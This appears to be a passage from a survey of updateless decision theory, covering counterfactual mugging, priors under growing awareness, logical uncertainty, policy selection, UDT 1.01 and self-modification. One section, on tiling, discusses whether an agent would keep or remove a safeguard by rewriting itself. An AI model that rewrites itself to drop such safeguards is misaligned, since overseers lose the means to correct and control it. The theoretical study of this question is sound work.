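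An opponent may still be able to influence the agent's policy by choosing *which* possibilities she discovers. Suppose Alice divides her probability equally among all the types of predictor she can think of. A complete list would contain 100 types, of which one always dares and the other 99 would swerve if they expected her to dare. With that list, *p* would be 1 per cent, and she would keep daring for an expected payoff of −0.1. But if she starts with only one of the 99 types in mind, and a dare makes her think of only the type that always dares, *p* is 50 per cent and she swerves for a payoff of −1. Judged by the complete list, she would have done better to keep her original policy. Dividing probability equally is a crude method, but an opponent can influence any method whose answer depends on which possibilities are on the list.

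The value of *p* may also depend on how agents like Alice behave. If they give way to strategies they hadn't imagined, more opponents will adopt such strategies, just as a reputation for paying Omega attracts impostors. If the prior accounts for this, *p* will be higher, which gives Alice more reason to swerve and her opponents more reason to commit.

### How probable should the new possibility have seemed?

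Macé and colleagues leave the method for setting priors open. The best-known proposal is Karni and Vierø's *reverse Bayesianism*, which says that awareness growth should not change the relative probabilities of the things an agent was already aware of. If A and B are incompatible, P is the old probability function and P⁺ the new one, then

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B)

whenever P(A) and P(B) are both positive. The new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion to what they had.

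As Schipper notes, this doesn't determine the new probabilities. Suppose Alice had distinguished two kinds of ordinary predictor, cautious and bold, and thought the cautious kind three times as likely. After her discovery she might give the cautious kind 60 per cent, the bold kind 20 per cent and the kind that always dares 20 per cent, or she might give them 72, 24 and 4 per cent. Both keep the ratio of cautious to bold at three to one, but she swerves with the first set of probabilities and dares with the second.

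She could have prepared for surprises by including a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that the truth is something she hasn't thought of. Schipper gives the example of an agent drawing from an urn, who expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4 and some unknown colour with probability 1/4. When she draws a green ball, she keeps the probabilities of red and blue the same and divides the remaining quarter between green and colours still unknown. If Alice had reserved 5 per cent for unknown types of predictor and used the same method, no newly discovered type could get more than 5 per cent, so she would keep daring no matter which new type she thought of.

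In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson doubt that catch-alls make sense in general. To define "none of the above", an agent seems to need to grasp the complete set of possibilities, including those it can't yet describe.

They also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. In one counterexample, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she would be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had never thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely *relative to* a possibility you had already considered, that they are just warm friends. Reverse Bayesianism rules out that change, though it seems reasonable.

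The same can happen with predictors. Suppose an agent thinks Omega is four times as likely as No-mega, so it plans to pay. It then thinks for the first time of a society that builds predictors to discourage gullibility, and decides that No-mega should have been as likely as Omega, in which case it should refuse to pay. Under reverse Bayesianism, the ratio would stay at four to one and the agent would still pay.

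A defender could say that in such cases the agent's awareness first grows while the ratios stay fixed, and the agent then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this second step would be odd, because nothing would prompt the learning. They think a new possibility can change how an agent understands the old ones, so no clear boundary separates the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. They accept that the ratios should stay fixed when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

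Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, *Awareness Rigidity*. Let T be the proposition that one of the possibilities the agent used to recognise is true. The principle says that P⁺(A | T) = P(A), so the agent keeps its old probabilities conditional on T. This allows the surprise party to change the ratio, provided that the old ratio still holds when the agent assumes there is no party. But some discoveries only divide old possibilities more finely, as when someone choosing a film realises that its language could be easy or hard. T is then certain, so every old probability has to stay the same. They think that is wrong too. If you expect the cinema's owner to choose easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, the realisation should make you more confident that the film is a thriller.

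### Separating the idea from the evidence

Alice's dare gives her both a new idea and evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) shows that a person's beliefs after a surprise can reflect both awareness growth and conventional updating, even if the person follows reverse Bayesianism. An open-minded agent has to separate the two, because it revises its prior to account for the new idea but not for the evidence. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes a different division, in which the agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs to the new possibilities.

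Alice can separate them by asking what probability she would have given to predictors who always dare if a friend had mentioned such predictors before the game. If the answer is 5 per cent, she should keep daring. If she counted the dare as evidence, she would reason that an ordinary predictor would have swerved, conclude that this one always dares, and swerve. An ordinary predictor could then beat her just by daring. Steele and Stefánsson's complaint about an unprompted second step has less force here, because Alice did observe the dare.

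Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revisit their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* develops this idea with the example of Lizard World, in which an agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to ending up in a world whose lizards greatly reward anyone with an updateful policy. The agent finds itself on Earth but still refuses to pay Omega because of the lizards' reward. The post argues that such an agent should be able to learn that its prior was bad.

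However, an agent that can revise its prior whenever it learns something may stop being updateless. After hearing "tails", it could decide that the correct prior gave tails a probability of 1, and refuse to pay at once. In another of the post's examples, Omega comes back every week to ask for $100, based on the same coin toss each time. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. An agent that revises its prior only for new possibilities pays forever, because it encounters no new possibilities after the first visit. The post considers a principle called *Eventual Learning*, under which the agent must sooner or later act on everything it has observed, and so eventually stops paying. The post does not firmly endorse this principle, and it leaves open which facts an agent should be updateless about.

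These cases suggest another test for a proposed rule:

- **New possibilities.** When an agent conceives of something that its prior left out, the rule must tell it which policy to follow and where the new probabilities come from. The answer should not depend on whether the agent got the idea from a friend or from an opponent, and an opponent should not be able to control it by choosing which ideas to raise.

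The closed-minded rule fails when a discovery makes the planned act impossible. The unexploitable version fails because it treats the friend's warning and the predictor's dare differently. The ex ante optimal version treats them the same if Alice would assign the same *p* in both cases. But it needs a way to choose *p* that an opponent can't manipulate by revealing one possibility and hiding the other 98.

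## Should a commitment hold against the agent's own calculations?

An agent can learn something new just by working out what follows from what it already knows. Nesov's second 2009 post on the mugging, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega says the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 if it was even.

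A swindler could win every time by knowing more digits than the agent and asking only about even ones. Nesov's Omega does not choose the digit to make a profit, so an agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to think it is more likely to be even than odd. Under the agent's prior, a policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950, the same as in the coin version.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

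Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that prior, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. If the digit is even, paying is therefore worth −$100 before the agent has calculated anything. This assumption is called *logical omniscience*. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) points out that it absurdly implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows all the theorems. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the assumption with Alexei, a video game player who can hold an entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do.

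Real agents have *logical uncertainty*, meaning they are unsure about facts they could in principle work out. *Logical Induction* gives a formal account of how to reason in this state. A *logical inductor* assigns prices to mathematical statements, as a betting market would, and treats the prices as probabilities. It must set them so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. A trader may still beat the inductor for a while, so this condition is weaker than ruling out every Dutch book.

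If no efficient trading algorithm can find a pattern in the late digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value of such a digit a probability of about 10 per cent, and so about 50 per cent to "even". Once it has proved that the digit is 8, its probability for "even" goes to 1. A logical inductor can therefore supply the prior that an updateless agent needs, but its probabilities change as it computes, so the agent has to decide which stage to use.

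### What Omega has to imagine

Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega wants to know whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. Omega could tell a simulated copy of the agent that the digit is even, but the copy might check and find that this is false.

That possibility helps an agent whose policy is to pay unless it confirms by calculation that the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the copy fails to confirm that it is even and pays, so the real agent gets $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent confirms this and keeps its $100. Its expected gain is $5,000, more than it would expect from always paying.

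Nesov's Omega prevents this with what he calls "surgery". It finds the part of the copy's code that works out whether the digit is odd and reverses the result. The copy then behaves as if it had confirmed that the digit was even.

| Agent's policy when asked | Omega lets the copy calculate | Omega replaces the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the calculation shows | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay unless the calculation confirms "even" | $5,000 | $0 |
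| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

The surgery is the only reason the agent loses by acting on its own calculation. One commenter doubted that the surgery has a definite meaning, and asked how Omega would work out what someone would do if 0 were odd. He concluded that the answer depends on how Omega is programmed, so no decision theory could handle every such problem consistently. Nesov replied that knowledge of a remote digit enters the agent's thinking through one procedure, whose output Omega can replace without creating a contradiction. A belief about whether 1 is even affects far more of the agent's thinking, so it would be much harder to change, but he saw this as a difference of degree.

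If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a falsehood. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that Omega should believe whichever statement has the shorter proof. Another reader objected that a very short proof that the digit is odd would give short proofs of both statements. The method therefore needs a digit that is harder to work out than the agent's behaviour, which rules out muggings based on sums like 2 + 2.

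### Why pay after checking?

An agent that has checked the digit knows it could never have won the $10,000. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compares Omega's request to being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4, but it also gives a reason to pay. In its example, an AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi and has to write a program, which will have plenty of computing power, to answer Omega on its behalf. By choosing what the program will do, the AI accepts or declines a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI is willing to bet on digits at all, it should accept, which means writing a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

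One participant in the discussion thought the agent should probably still refuse. In updateless decision theory, an agent uses observations to locate itself within a fixed collection of possible worlds, and its plan covers all of them. A mathematical discovery can change the collection itself, which can change the value of the whole plan. He didn't know how an agent should weigh its view of the plan before such a discovery against its view afterwards.

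### Why not learn everything first?

Doing more mathematics usually helps an agent. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* proposes that an agent following the right theory should pay Omega in the pi version of counterfactual mugging, but still calculate the digit when someone offers an ordinary bet on it.

Deciding when to act on its calculations is easy if the agent knows what is coming. Suppose it will face Omega and also a quiz that pays $1,000 for saying whether the same digit is odd or even. If it ignores its calculations in both, it expects $4,950 from Omega and $500 from the quiz, for a total of $5,450. If it acts on them in both, it wins the quiz but gets nothing from Omega, for a total of $1,000. The best policy is to calculate for the quiz and pay Omega regardless of the result, which is worth $5,950.

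Agents usually don't know in advance which situations they will meet or which facts will matter in them, and finding a good policy takes calculation. They may do better not to act on some of the results.

If the agent learns everything first and then decides which facts to use, it will refuse to pay. Once it knows the digit is even, ignoring the digit means paying $100 for nothing, so it decides to use the digit. To decide to pay, it must compare using the digit with ignoring it based on the beliefs it had before the calculation, and then what it learned plays no part in the decision. Yudkowsky's point that information can't harm an agent with a settled policy still holds, but the agent has to settle on paying before it calculates the digit.

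The agent also can't settle everything at the start, because the number of policies grows too quickly. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of forum posts about making updateless decision theory practical, describes this growth. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, an agent that acts for five steps has 31 points at which it might have to choose, and so 2³¹, or about 2 billion, policies. For ten steps there are 1,023 such points and about 10³⁰⁸ policies. *UDT1.01* also notes that the formula assumes the agent has a huge amount of information about how the world responds to each policy, but doesn't specify where that information comes from.

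Diffractor calls an observation *plannable* if the agent could decide in advance how to react to it, and *unplanned* if it couldn't or didn't. Estimates of how well each policy would do are usually unplanned, because the agent calculates them while choosing its policy. It could try to plan its reactions to those estimates too, but evaluating the larger plan would take further calculations, and it wouldn't have planned for their results either.

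A mathematical argument also favors thinking longer, much like Good's argument that free information never hurts. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, logical inductors come to prefer postponing a decision if choosing an act now is worth no more than the value they expect their future selves to give it. This condition fails when an opponent can see commitments made now but can't foresee later choices. It also fails when Omega replaces the result, because committing now to pay is worth $4,950, but an agent that waits and then acts on the digit will refuse.

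### Acting on calculations but not on observations

A reader of Soto's post on updatelessness proposed that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but act on whatever it calculates. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss, and it would never need to fear thinking about its opponent, which is the fear that drives commitment races.

In the pi version, this agent pays if it relies on Omega's announcement of the digit, which counts as an observation, but refuses if it checks the digit itself. Before checking, it would therefore pay up to $4,950 to have its calculator taken away. The reader accepted that his rule loses money in such cases, but thought they would be rare and that the agent could often arrange an outside commitment instead. He had no theorem to support this judgement about which losses are acceptable.

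One of Soto's two objections draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp boundary between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on how the world is. The reader answered that an agent has a prior over possible universes and a channel for receiving observations, and that anything it works out internally counts as calculation.

That defines a boundary, but the verdict then depends on how the agent is built. An agent that reads the digit off a pocket calculator has made an observation and pays, while one that does the same sum in its head refuses. The two sources of knowledge can also depend on each other. In an example from the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a safe contains a fact about the world and solving a mathematical problem reveals the combination, so not knowing what is in the safe feels exactly like not knowing the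 solution.

Soto's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the boundary. Some agents may commit before calculating what others will do, and an agent that acts on its calculations will give way once it works out that they are committed. The reader hadn't seen a realistic bargaining case in which ignoring one's calculations helps, and suspected that doing so mostly leads to terrible decisions.

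### Choosing a policy early

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, instead uses time to decide which calculations a commitment should hold against. Let Pₙ be the beliefs of a logical inductor after *n* steps of thought. At a much earlier step, *f*(*n*), the agent uses its current beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the later beliefs Pₙ as input and produces an action. For instance, if *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, an agent that thinks for a million steps chooses its policy after about 20.

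In the pi version, the agent gives "even" a probability of about 1/2 at the early stage, so it chooses a policy of paying. It may later prove that the digit is 8, but the policy already determines how it responds to that proof. The same policy can let the agent use its later beliefs to answer a quiz. If the agent can calculate the digit at the early stage, it refuses to pay.

The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a Newcomb problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor has predicted, which gives it a reason to take both boxes. But if it chooses its policy at a stage the predictor can simulate, one-boxing is the better choice because the predictor will respond to it.

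Demski's results describe what the agent does in the long run, as *n* grows, not how well it does after any particular amount of thought. They also don't specify *f*. A slower-growing *f* allows the agent to pay on easier digits, but it also bases the agent's decisions on a less informed stage. If that stage had not yet learned that about half of the digits are odd, and gave "odd" a probability below 1 in 101, the agent would refuse. The agent might also accept bargains that depend on nonsense.

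Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the middle one. Demski replied that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An AI that ignores too much may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate. Soto added that extra stages give more protection against harmful knowledge but also put the earliest and silliest stage in charge of the rest. He thinks no general method can solve this, because an agent could identify the right information to ignore only by thinking about it or by having a lucky prior.

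Another proposal was to look for muggings at the start and decide then to ignore the coin. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging.

Giving the early stage more time can cause a different failure. In the Troll Bridge problem, staying put is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10. The agent sometimes tries a policy at random in order to learn, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses during one of these experiments, leaving it with 0. The agent ought to cross whenever it isn't experimenting, but it can reason as follows:

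1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to 0.
2. The early stage would then believe this and choose a policy of staying put.
3. If the agent crossed anyway, it would have to be experimenting.
4. The troll would blow up the bridge, so crossing would indeed lead to 0.

So if the claim "crossing leads to 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble for the agent choosing between $5 and $10, the claim is therefore provable, and the agent doesn't cross. Any *f* that keeps growing will eventually give the early stage enough time to find this argument. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

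### Deferring to an earlier self

In Diffractor's UDT 1.01, the agent judges different kinds of effects of an act with the beliefs of different selves, instead of choosing its policy at a single moment. It uses its current beliefs for ordinary effects on the future. For effects on its own past, such as a driver's decision to rescue it, it uses the beliefs of the past self that was affected. For effects on situations that did not occur, it uses the beliefs of the most recent self that didn't yet know which way things would go. It also corrects for cases where a past self expected the later one to misjudge the value of an early commitment.

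An agent that has just calculated that the digit is even therefore decides using the probabilities it held before the calculation. At that point it gave each parity a probability of 1/2, so it expected a policy of paying to gain 0.5 × $10,000 from odd digits and lose 0.5 × $100 from even ones. Because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, the agent pays the $100.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains why the agent should consult only that earlier self. The agent can't consult a counterpart who found an odd digit, because there is no fact about what one would believe if pi had different digits, and the counterpart could never have bound the agent to anything. It can't consult its future self either, because it doesn't yet have that self's beliefs. Any self that already knew the digit would disregard the $10,000, and a much earlier self would have preferred to leave the commitment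 to a better-informed successor.

The agent can still break a promise if keeping it turns out to be far worse than the earlier self imagined. For example, the agent could keep the $100 if handing it over meant going without urgent medicine.

An agent following this rule can pay even on an easy digit, as long as it once thought about such offers without knowing the digit. But someone who memorised the digit at school, before having any view about offers like Omega's, was never in that position and presumably refuses.

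| Rule | Agent takes Omega's word for the digit | Agent calculates a hard digit after hearing the offer | Agent knew the digit before it could judge such offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on calculations but not on observations | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Policy selection | pay | pay | refuse |
| UDT 1.01 | pay | pay | probably refuse |

Diffractor reports that, whatever the agent currently does after some plannable observation, mixing in a little UDT 1.01 helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. This doesn't show that the agent will find the best policy overall, and Diffractor calls the assumptions worryingly strong.

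The main simplification is to assume that the environment is *locally affine*, meaning that the probability of each next observation changes linearly with the agent's action probabilities. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, describing such an environment takes about 4 million numbers, while an unrestricted one takes more than 10³⁰⁸. The stricter form of the assumption, in which the linear rule never gives impossible probabilities, also excludes environments that reward one exact policy and punish every deviation from it forever, where an agent could never outgrow its earliest commitments.

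Even in a locally affine environment, small improvements are not trivial to find. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, winning 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise. The monster is prepared with the same probability *p* that the agent fights. The agent's expected reward is

0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²

which is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. An agent that fights when it expects *p* to be below 1/4, and otherwise plays safe, should end up fighting about a quarter of the time if it predicts itself well. In larger problems, the same method may settle on a policy that no small change improves but a large change would.

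Diffractor could not get UDT 1.01 to work with a logical inductor supplying its beliefs. Diffractor planned a ten-part series on UDT 1.01, with an algorithm in the eighth part, but the series' forum page lists only five parts.

### What to update on

Soto and Demski used logical inductors to build logical learning into their framework, hoping to combine the benefits of learning with those of early commitment. Soto reports that the work only made the conflict between the two look more fundamental. The framework has a free parameter, the set of facts that the agent updates on, and their mathematics does not determine what it should be.

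Many *partly updateless* rules lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing. Two facts give four possible rules, since an agent may act on both, on neither, or on just one. An agent that ignores only the digit of pi is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only its opponent's character, so we can't rank the rules on a single scale and look for the right point on it. Soto thinks agents will have to guess which kinds of discovery are usually safe to act on.

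*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* shows how easily an agent can be updateless about the wrong thing. Its agent stays uncertain about which logical theory is true, but it needed to stay uncertain about the results of calculations. Every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic gives the same 10,000th digit of pi, so considering other theories would not restore the possibility that the digit is odd, which is the case in which Omega pays.

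These difficulties lead to a further test for a proposed rule:

- **Unfinished thinking.** An agent must be able to follow the rule before it has worked out all the consequences of what it knows. The rule must tell it when to stop thinking and act, and which later results may change its plan, without relying on results it does not yet have.

UDT 1.1, Dai's repaired version of updateless decision theory, fails this test because it requires the agent to evaluate every policy before acting. Policy selection lets the agent act at any stage, but someone has to choose *f*, and choosing it well requires knowing roughly how hard it is to do the calculations the agent should ignore.

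## Would an agent keep its rule if it could rewrite itself?

An agent that could edit its own program could choose how early to settle on a policy, and could also replace its whole decision theory. A theory has *self-endorsement* if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it when it could switch to any other theory without penalty.

### Keeping a plan and keeping a rule

An agent can fail this test without breaking a plan. A sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent because it adopts only plans it expects to carry out. It never plans to pay Omega, so its expected gain is $0.

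Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself, before the toss, into one that pays. It can do this at once, and it can work out by backward reasoning that the agent it becomes will hand over the $100. The rewrite has an expected value of $4,950, so it goes ahead. It has discarded the rule it used to plan, though it hasn't broken any plan. Since the rewrite is free, this objection doesn't depend on what contracts cost.

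### What a causal decision theorist would become

A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would not quite become an updateless one, because it counts only what the rewrite causes. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Wednesday, and Omega will toss the coin on Friday. If Omega makes its prediction on Thursday, the new program will affect the prediction, and a program that pays is worth $4,950.

If Omega made its prediction on Tuesday, nothing the agent does on Wednesday can change it. Let *c* be the agent's probability that Omega predicted payment. Then the two programs are worth, in dollars:

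- Pay on tails: 0.5 × 10,000*c* − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000*c* − 50
- Refuse on tails: 0.5 × 10,000*c* = 5,000*c*

Paying leaves the agent $50 worse off whatever *c* is. The agent therefore writes a program that pays predictors who predict after Wednesday and refuses those who predicted earlier. A reliable Omega would have foreseen this on Tuesday, so it pays nothing on heads.

In Newcomb's problem, the new program likewise takes one box if the prediction came after the rewrite and both boxes if it came before. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a version in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. No rewrite can come early enough to influence her, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even if it has been able to bind itself all its life.

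An EDT agent treats its choice of program as evidence about what Omega predicted, even if Omega made the prediction before the agent chose. But if the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, it won't write a program that pays, because it can no longer win the prize.

| Omega predicts | Agent learns of tails | CDT agent's new program | EDT agent's new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the rewrite | after the rewrite | pay | pay |
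| before the rewrite | after the rewrite | refuse | pay |
| before or after | before the rewrite | refuse | refuse |

An updateless agent whose prior includes Omega's offer but not the result pays in all three cases, and has no need of a rewrite.

After rewriting itself, the CDT agent sometimes won't be able to tell when Omega made its prediction. Let *d* be the probability that the prediction comes after the rewrite. Paying whenever the date is unclear gains 5,000*d* − 50 dollars on average, so the policy is worth adopting if *d* is above 1 per cent.

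The date of the rewrite can determine whether an agent pays. A second CDT agent might be just like the first but have rewritten itself on Monday instead of Wednesday. When both meet the Omega that made its predictions on Tuesday, the Monday agent pays on tails and expects $4,950, while the Wednesday agent refuses and expects nothing. By Friday the two may agree about every fact and want the same things, but they still act differently because of a date that no longer affects anything either can bring about.

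Neither agent has to see this as a reason to change again. If the new program evaluates later rewrites from the standpoint the agent had when it wrote the program, the Wednesday agent will keep refusing Tuesday's predictors. So although CDT is not self-endorsing, the rule a CDT agent replaces it with can be.

Putting off the rewrite also has an expected cost, which is $4.95 a day if the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that Omega will make a prediction about it. The same incentive to commit early drives commitment races.

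### Theories that recommend themselves

Philosophers have studied a similar property under the name *self-recommendation*. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can ask whether an agent using a method would choose that same method. Meacham makes this precise with *comprehensive strategies*, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A theory is self-recommending, given an agent's probabilities and values, if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

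Some failures of self-recommendation don't count against a theory. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before she can bet on it, would like her later self to bet on heads no matter what, but only because her memory will fail. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization and keep the same values, and who expect that they will almost certainly follow the theory.

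Even with these restrictions, both standard theories fail. EDT fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an agent following EDT takes both boxes even though EDT ranks a strategy of taking only one far higher.

CDT fails in a case called Satan's Apple, which involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on, but accepting infinitely many gets her expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she accepts each one and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Accepting only the first 100 would have given her almost 1.

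Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who introduced this case, blame Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself, not on her decision theory. If she could bind herself at the start, CDT would tell her to accept some finite number of pieces. Before seeing what the boxes held, an EDT agent could likewise bind itself to take only one. Meacham notes that both theories pass the test if we consider only agents with this ability, but he rejects the excuse. The excuse is especially weak for a rule about precommitment, because it assumes that something other than the rule holds the agent to its plans.

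Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a theory that fails to recommend itself can't be correct. If such a theory were correct, its verdicts about what is permissible would all be true, including the verdict that using it is impermissible. But surely it can't be irrational to use a theory that is always right about what is rational.

Pettigrew shows that ordinary expected utility theory passes this test. Whatever problem the agent will face, the act with the highest expected utility is at least as good, by the agent's own probabilities, as the act any other theory would pick. Averaging over all the problems it might face preserves this ranking. But the proof assumes that the states of the world are independent of what the agent chooses. Omega breaks this assumption by making the prize on heads depend on what the agent would do on tails. Pettigrew leaves open whether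 CDT and EDT pass.

A theory that recommends itself isn't necessarily good. As Pettigrew says, a theory that permits every option recommends itself. So does maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his setting, the agent might face a problem where every option could yield the lowest possible utility, so all theories have the same worst case and maximin ranks none of them above itself.

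The results also depend on how one sets up the test. Pettigrew concluded in a draft that nearly all the rules for agents with imprecise probabilities undermine themselves. In the published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek find that popular rules of this kind never straightforwardly undermine themselves, though they often require the agent to choose as an expected utility maximiser would. Theories that accommodate attitudes to risk still undermine themselves for some beliefs about which decisions lie ahead.

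### When a property tiles

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) tries to prove that certain agents would leave themselves as they are. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. This matters for AI safety because a safeguard is of little use in a system that would rather remove it. The paper treats the agent at each moment as a separate decision-maker. An earlier decision-maker *trusts* a later one if it does not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance, and any claim of trust has to specify which modifications are available.

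In the model, some of the agent's acts are self-modifications, which fix how it will respond to particular observations. Each self-modification has a dummy version that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, like a robot pretending to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that replaces every self-modification with its dummy version and then behaves as the modified agent would have. The main assumption, *Policy Fairness*, is that any two policies with the same eff(π) have the same expected utility.

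This is enough to show that an agent following UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself:

1. Take any policy π that includes a self-modification.
2. eff(π) includes none, so there is nothing left to replace, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective behaviour, and by Policy Fairness the same expected utility.
4. So no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification.

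In counterfactual mugging, rewriting oneself before the toss and then paying on tails is worth $4,950, the same as pretending to rewrite oneself and paying anyway. The theorem allows ties, so an updateless agent might still rewrite itself if it were indifferent.

Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. They want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call the *Vingean Principle*, which says that an agent must be able to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. UDT 1.0 looks more promising because the agent picks one response at a time, without knowing what the others will be.

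But an agent using UDT 1.0 sometimes has reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then has its memory of the choice erased, and must choose again after being told that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green $1. If it could rewrite itself to press green the second time, it could press green now and get $10.

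One way to exclude such cases is to assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each act in it to be at least as good as its own act. UDT 1.0 then tiles, but Demski and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming that the agent already trusts its choices. Their more interesting theorem lets each self-modification change only one response, and forbids it to trigger further modifications. The argument compares such a modification with the best ordinary act:

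1. Modifying the response to another observation is worth the same as pretending to modify it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway. (This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.)
2. That can't be worth more than the best available pair, made up of an ordinary act now and a response to the other observation.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that pair if the other response is whichever one belongs to it, even if it doesn't know which response that is.
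4. The agent is certain that this response is also the one that looks best when considered alone.
5. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it already expects to choose the response that looks best alone. Assuming that it will do so adds nothing, and an ordinary act is therefore worth at least as much as the modification.

The example of the red and green buttons violates step 4, because green belongs to the best pair but red looks better when judged alone. Step 3 is also demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches. The last theorem also uses nested expectations, so it requires an agent that can reason about its own probabilities without contradiction.

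### Rewriting for what one expects

A rival view treats updatelessness as a change that an agent makes to itself to prepare for situations it anticipates. The argument for this view starts with how far back an updateless agent's commitments should go. The strictest answer is to before the agent existed, because someone may have studied its design when deciding whether to build it. At that point the agent knew nothing about the world, so its commitments depend entirely on its prior. A more modest answer is that they should go back to when the agent first knew some basic facts. But the agent could simply rewrite itself then, and the only reason to make commitments retroactively is that no agent can think through all of them at once.

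On this view, the agent should use EDT and everything it currently knows to choose its policies, then rewrite itself to follow them. It will do well in the Newcomb-like problems it foresaw, which is arguably all one can ask. If it has already learned that the coin almost never lands heads, it won't commit to paying.

An updateless agent need not ignore such evidence either. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging with a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the agent sees 100 practice tosses and all of them land tails, it should give heads a probability of 1/102 on the real toss.

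If Omega bases the prize on what the agent would do after seeing the actual practice tosses, an updateless agent refuses to pay, because paying is worth it only if heads has a probability above 1/101. If Omega instead bases the chance of a prize on how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent pays. Let *e* be the prior probability of 100 tails in a row. Paying after that result raises the policy's expected prize money by 5,000*e* dollars and its expected payments by less than 100*e* dollars. The updateless agent therefore takes the practice results into account if Omega's prediction is based on those particular results, and otherwise ignores them. An EDT agent that rewrites itself only after the practice tosses would refuse in both versions.

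The rival view has the same problem with priors if the agent can rewrite itself freely from the moment it is created. The agent might then bind itself while it knows almost nothing, as the strictest updateless agent does. It may do slightly better with mathematics, since it can use whatever it has proved by the time of each rewrite, and it may need to prove a good deal before it sees any reason to rewrite itself. But EDT does not tile, so the agent could go through a series of increasingly strange programs, and nobody has a simple description of where the series would end.

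The two approaches also differ on Nesov's original case, where the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. An EDT agent that had never prepared for such a case would refuse to pay, then perhaps rewrite itself to pay in future muggings. A defender can call the first refusal a mistake made while learning, but if Omega plays only once, the agent has no later game in which to correct it.

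### Is the test circular?

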